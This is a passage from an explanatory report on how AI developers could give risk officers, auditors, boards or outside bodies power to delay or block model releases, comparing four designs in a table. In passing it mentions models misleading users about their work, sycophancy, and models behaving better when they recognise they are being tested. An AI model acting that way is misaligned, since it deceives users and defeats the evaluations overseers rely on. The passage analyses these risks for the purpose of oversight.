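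If these decisions were already made, the company would only have to measure the indicators and search for unexpected dangers during training and before release. The risk officer could also object before the company spent the money. In the first release example, having safeguards ready at the end of training was worth $0.6 billion more than waiting three months to add them.

An objection raised before training rests on weaker evidence, though, because the model doesn't exist yet. Scaling laws may predict its test scores reasonably well, but not whether it will mislead users about its work. A company that could block only the training run could not stop a finished model that turned out to have an unexpected problem. A company therefore needs a second decision before internal use and a third before release, each based on better evidence than the one before.

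### Four ways to arrange the power

The table again uses the example of the imaginary developer whose board accepted at most a 1% yearly chance of a major cyberattack. The product team estimated the risk from a public launch at 0.8%, and the risk function estimated it at 1.8%.

| Design | What happens to the launch | How a determined executive could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The chief executive considers the objection and decides | Launch anyway |
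| Veto with appeal to the board | It stops unless the risk officer relents or the board overrules the officer | Choose a compliant officer, or win over the board |
| Automatic stop at a preset limit | It stops if the rule uses the 1.8% estimate and goes ahead if it uses 0.8% | Control the estimate, or raise the limit |
| An outside body's veto | It waits until the body has reached its own view | Withhold information, or argue that the decision is outside the body's powers |

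Giving the risk function a purely advisory role is the easiest design to adopt and the closest to ordinary practice in banks. It keeps responsibility with the executive and does not let an overcautious risk officer stop useful products. For it to work, the risk officer needs a direct route to the board, protection from dismissal and a written answer to each serious objection. It fails when the chief executive is determined to release a model and the board won't intervene.

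Internal audit could make advice harder to dismiss. Schuett argues that directors depend on executives who may play down a risk, such as a head of research whose career would benefit from a launch. The chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. Auditors might repeat a calculation, or ask an engineer to break a safety rule to see whether anyone notices. They could also receive confidential complaints from staff. A head of audit who thinks management has accepted too much risk, and can't persuade it otherwise, must take the matter to the board.

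Schuett thinks most laboratories could start with an internal audit team of two full-time auditors and a head. In the 2023 survey of 51 experts, 86% agreed that laboratories should have an internal audit team. Schuett acknowledges that audits cost money, annoy researchers and may delay decisions. An audit of the tests for GPT-4 might have added weeks or months to the six months OpenAI spent on safety work before release. But rushing can also be expensive. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Studies in other industries link internal audit to better financial results and fraud prevention, but this is only indirect evidence that it would make AI safer.

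A veto that can be appealed to the board gives the risk officer's objection more force while leaving the final decision to the directors. The board, not the chief executive, should appoint and remove the officer, and the officer needs staff and computing power that the product team can't take away. Directors also have to be available at short notice and understand the dispute, or an appeal could take longer than fixing the model.

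This design is weakest where the same person controls management and the board. At Meta, an appeal against a risk officer's refusal would go to directors whom Mark Zuckerberg can replace. The design can also fail without the board noticing, because an officer who has never refused a launch may be afraid to object or may be receiving better proposals from the product teams. The board could try to tell which by asking how many proposals changed after the risk function reviewed them.

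If a launch stops automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, much as a failed test stops a batch of pills, nobody has to confront the chief executive. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks, found that performance improved significantly at banks whose boards adopted formal practices for setting risk appetite. This mildly supports deciding limits in advance, although better-run banks may simply have adopted the practices first.

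The rule needs a measurement that both sides accept, made by someone outside the product team. It also needs protection against last-minute changes. For instance, the board could apply new limits only to models whose training has not yet begun. Campos and colleagues admit that linking a test score to a real-world probability remains difficult. They also think that once models are capable enough to be dangerous, developers will need positive evidence of safety, not just low scores. When they wrote in early 2025, no method provided strong evidence of that kind for large language models. A rule that required it might therefore block every advanced model, while a looser rule might allow the release of a dangerous one.

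Automatic stops also can't catch problems that nobody thought to measure. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, and Anthropic's thresholds did not cover the hacking ability that led it to restrict Mythos Preview. A model that recognises when it is being tested may also behave better in the test than in use. Someone therefore needs the power to block the release of a model that has passed its tests.

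An outside body is the most independent of the four, since the chief executive can't dismiss its members. It might be a nonprofit, an ethics board or a government agency. Schuett notes that ethics boards vary widely, and that a company can choose whether to be bound by their decisions. Such boards can also be short-lived, as when Google closed its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it.

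Only a government could apply the same veto to every company in its territory, which would largely answer the objection that a domestic rival will release its model anyway. The government would have to publish its standard for blocking a release, decide quickly, and hire people who can test frontier models. The American government had not published such a standard when it made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5. A government might also be unable to stop foreign developers, particularly if they publish their weights.

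A body created by the company avoids some of these difficulties but depends heavily on the company for information. OpenAI's nonprofit has a part-time committee that can halt a release, but without its own staff, the committee would have to judge a model mainly from tests that OpenAI designed and ran.
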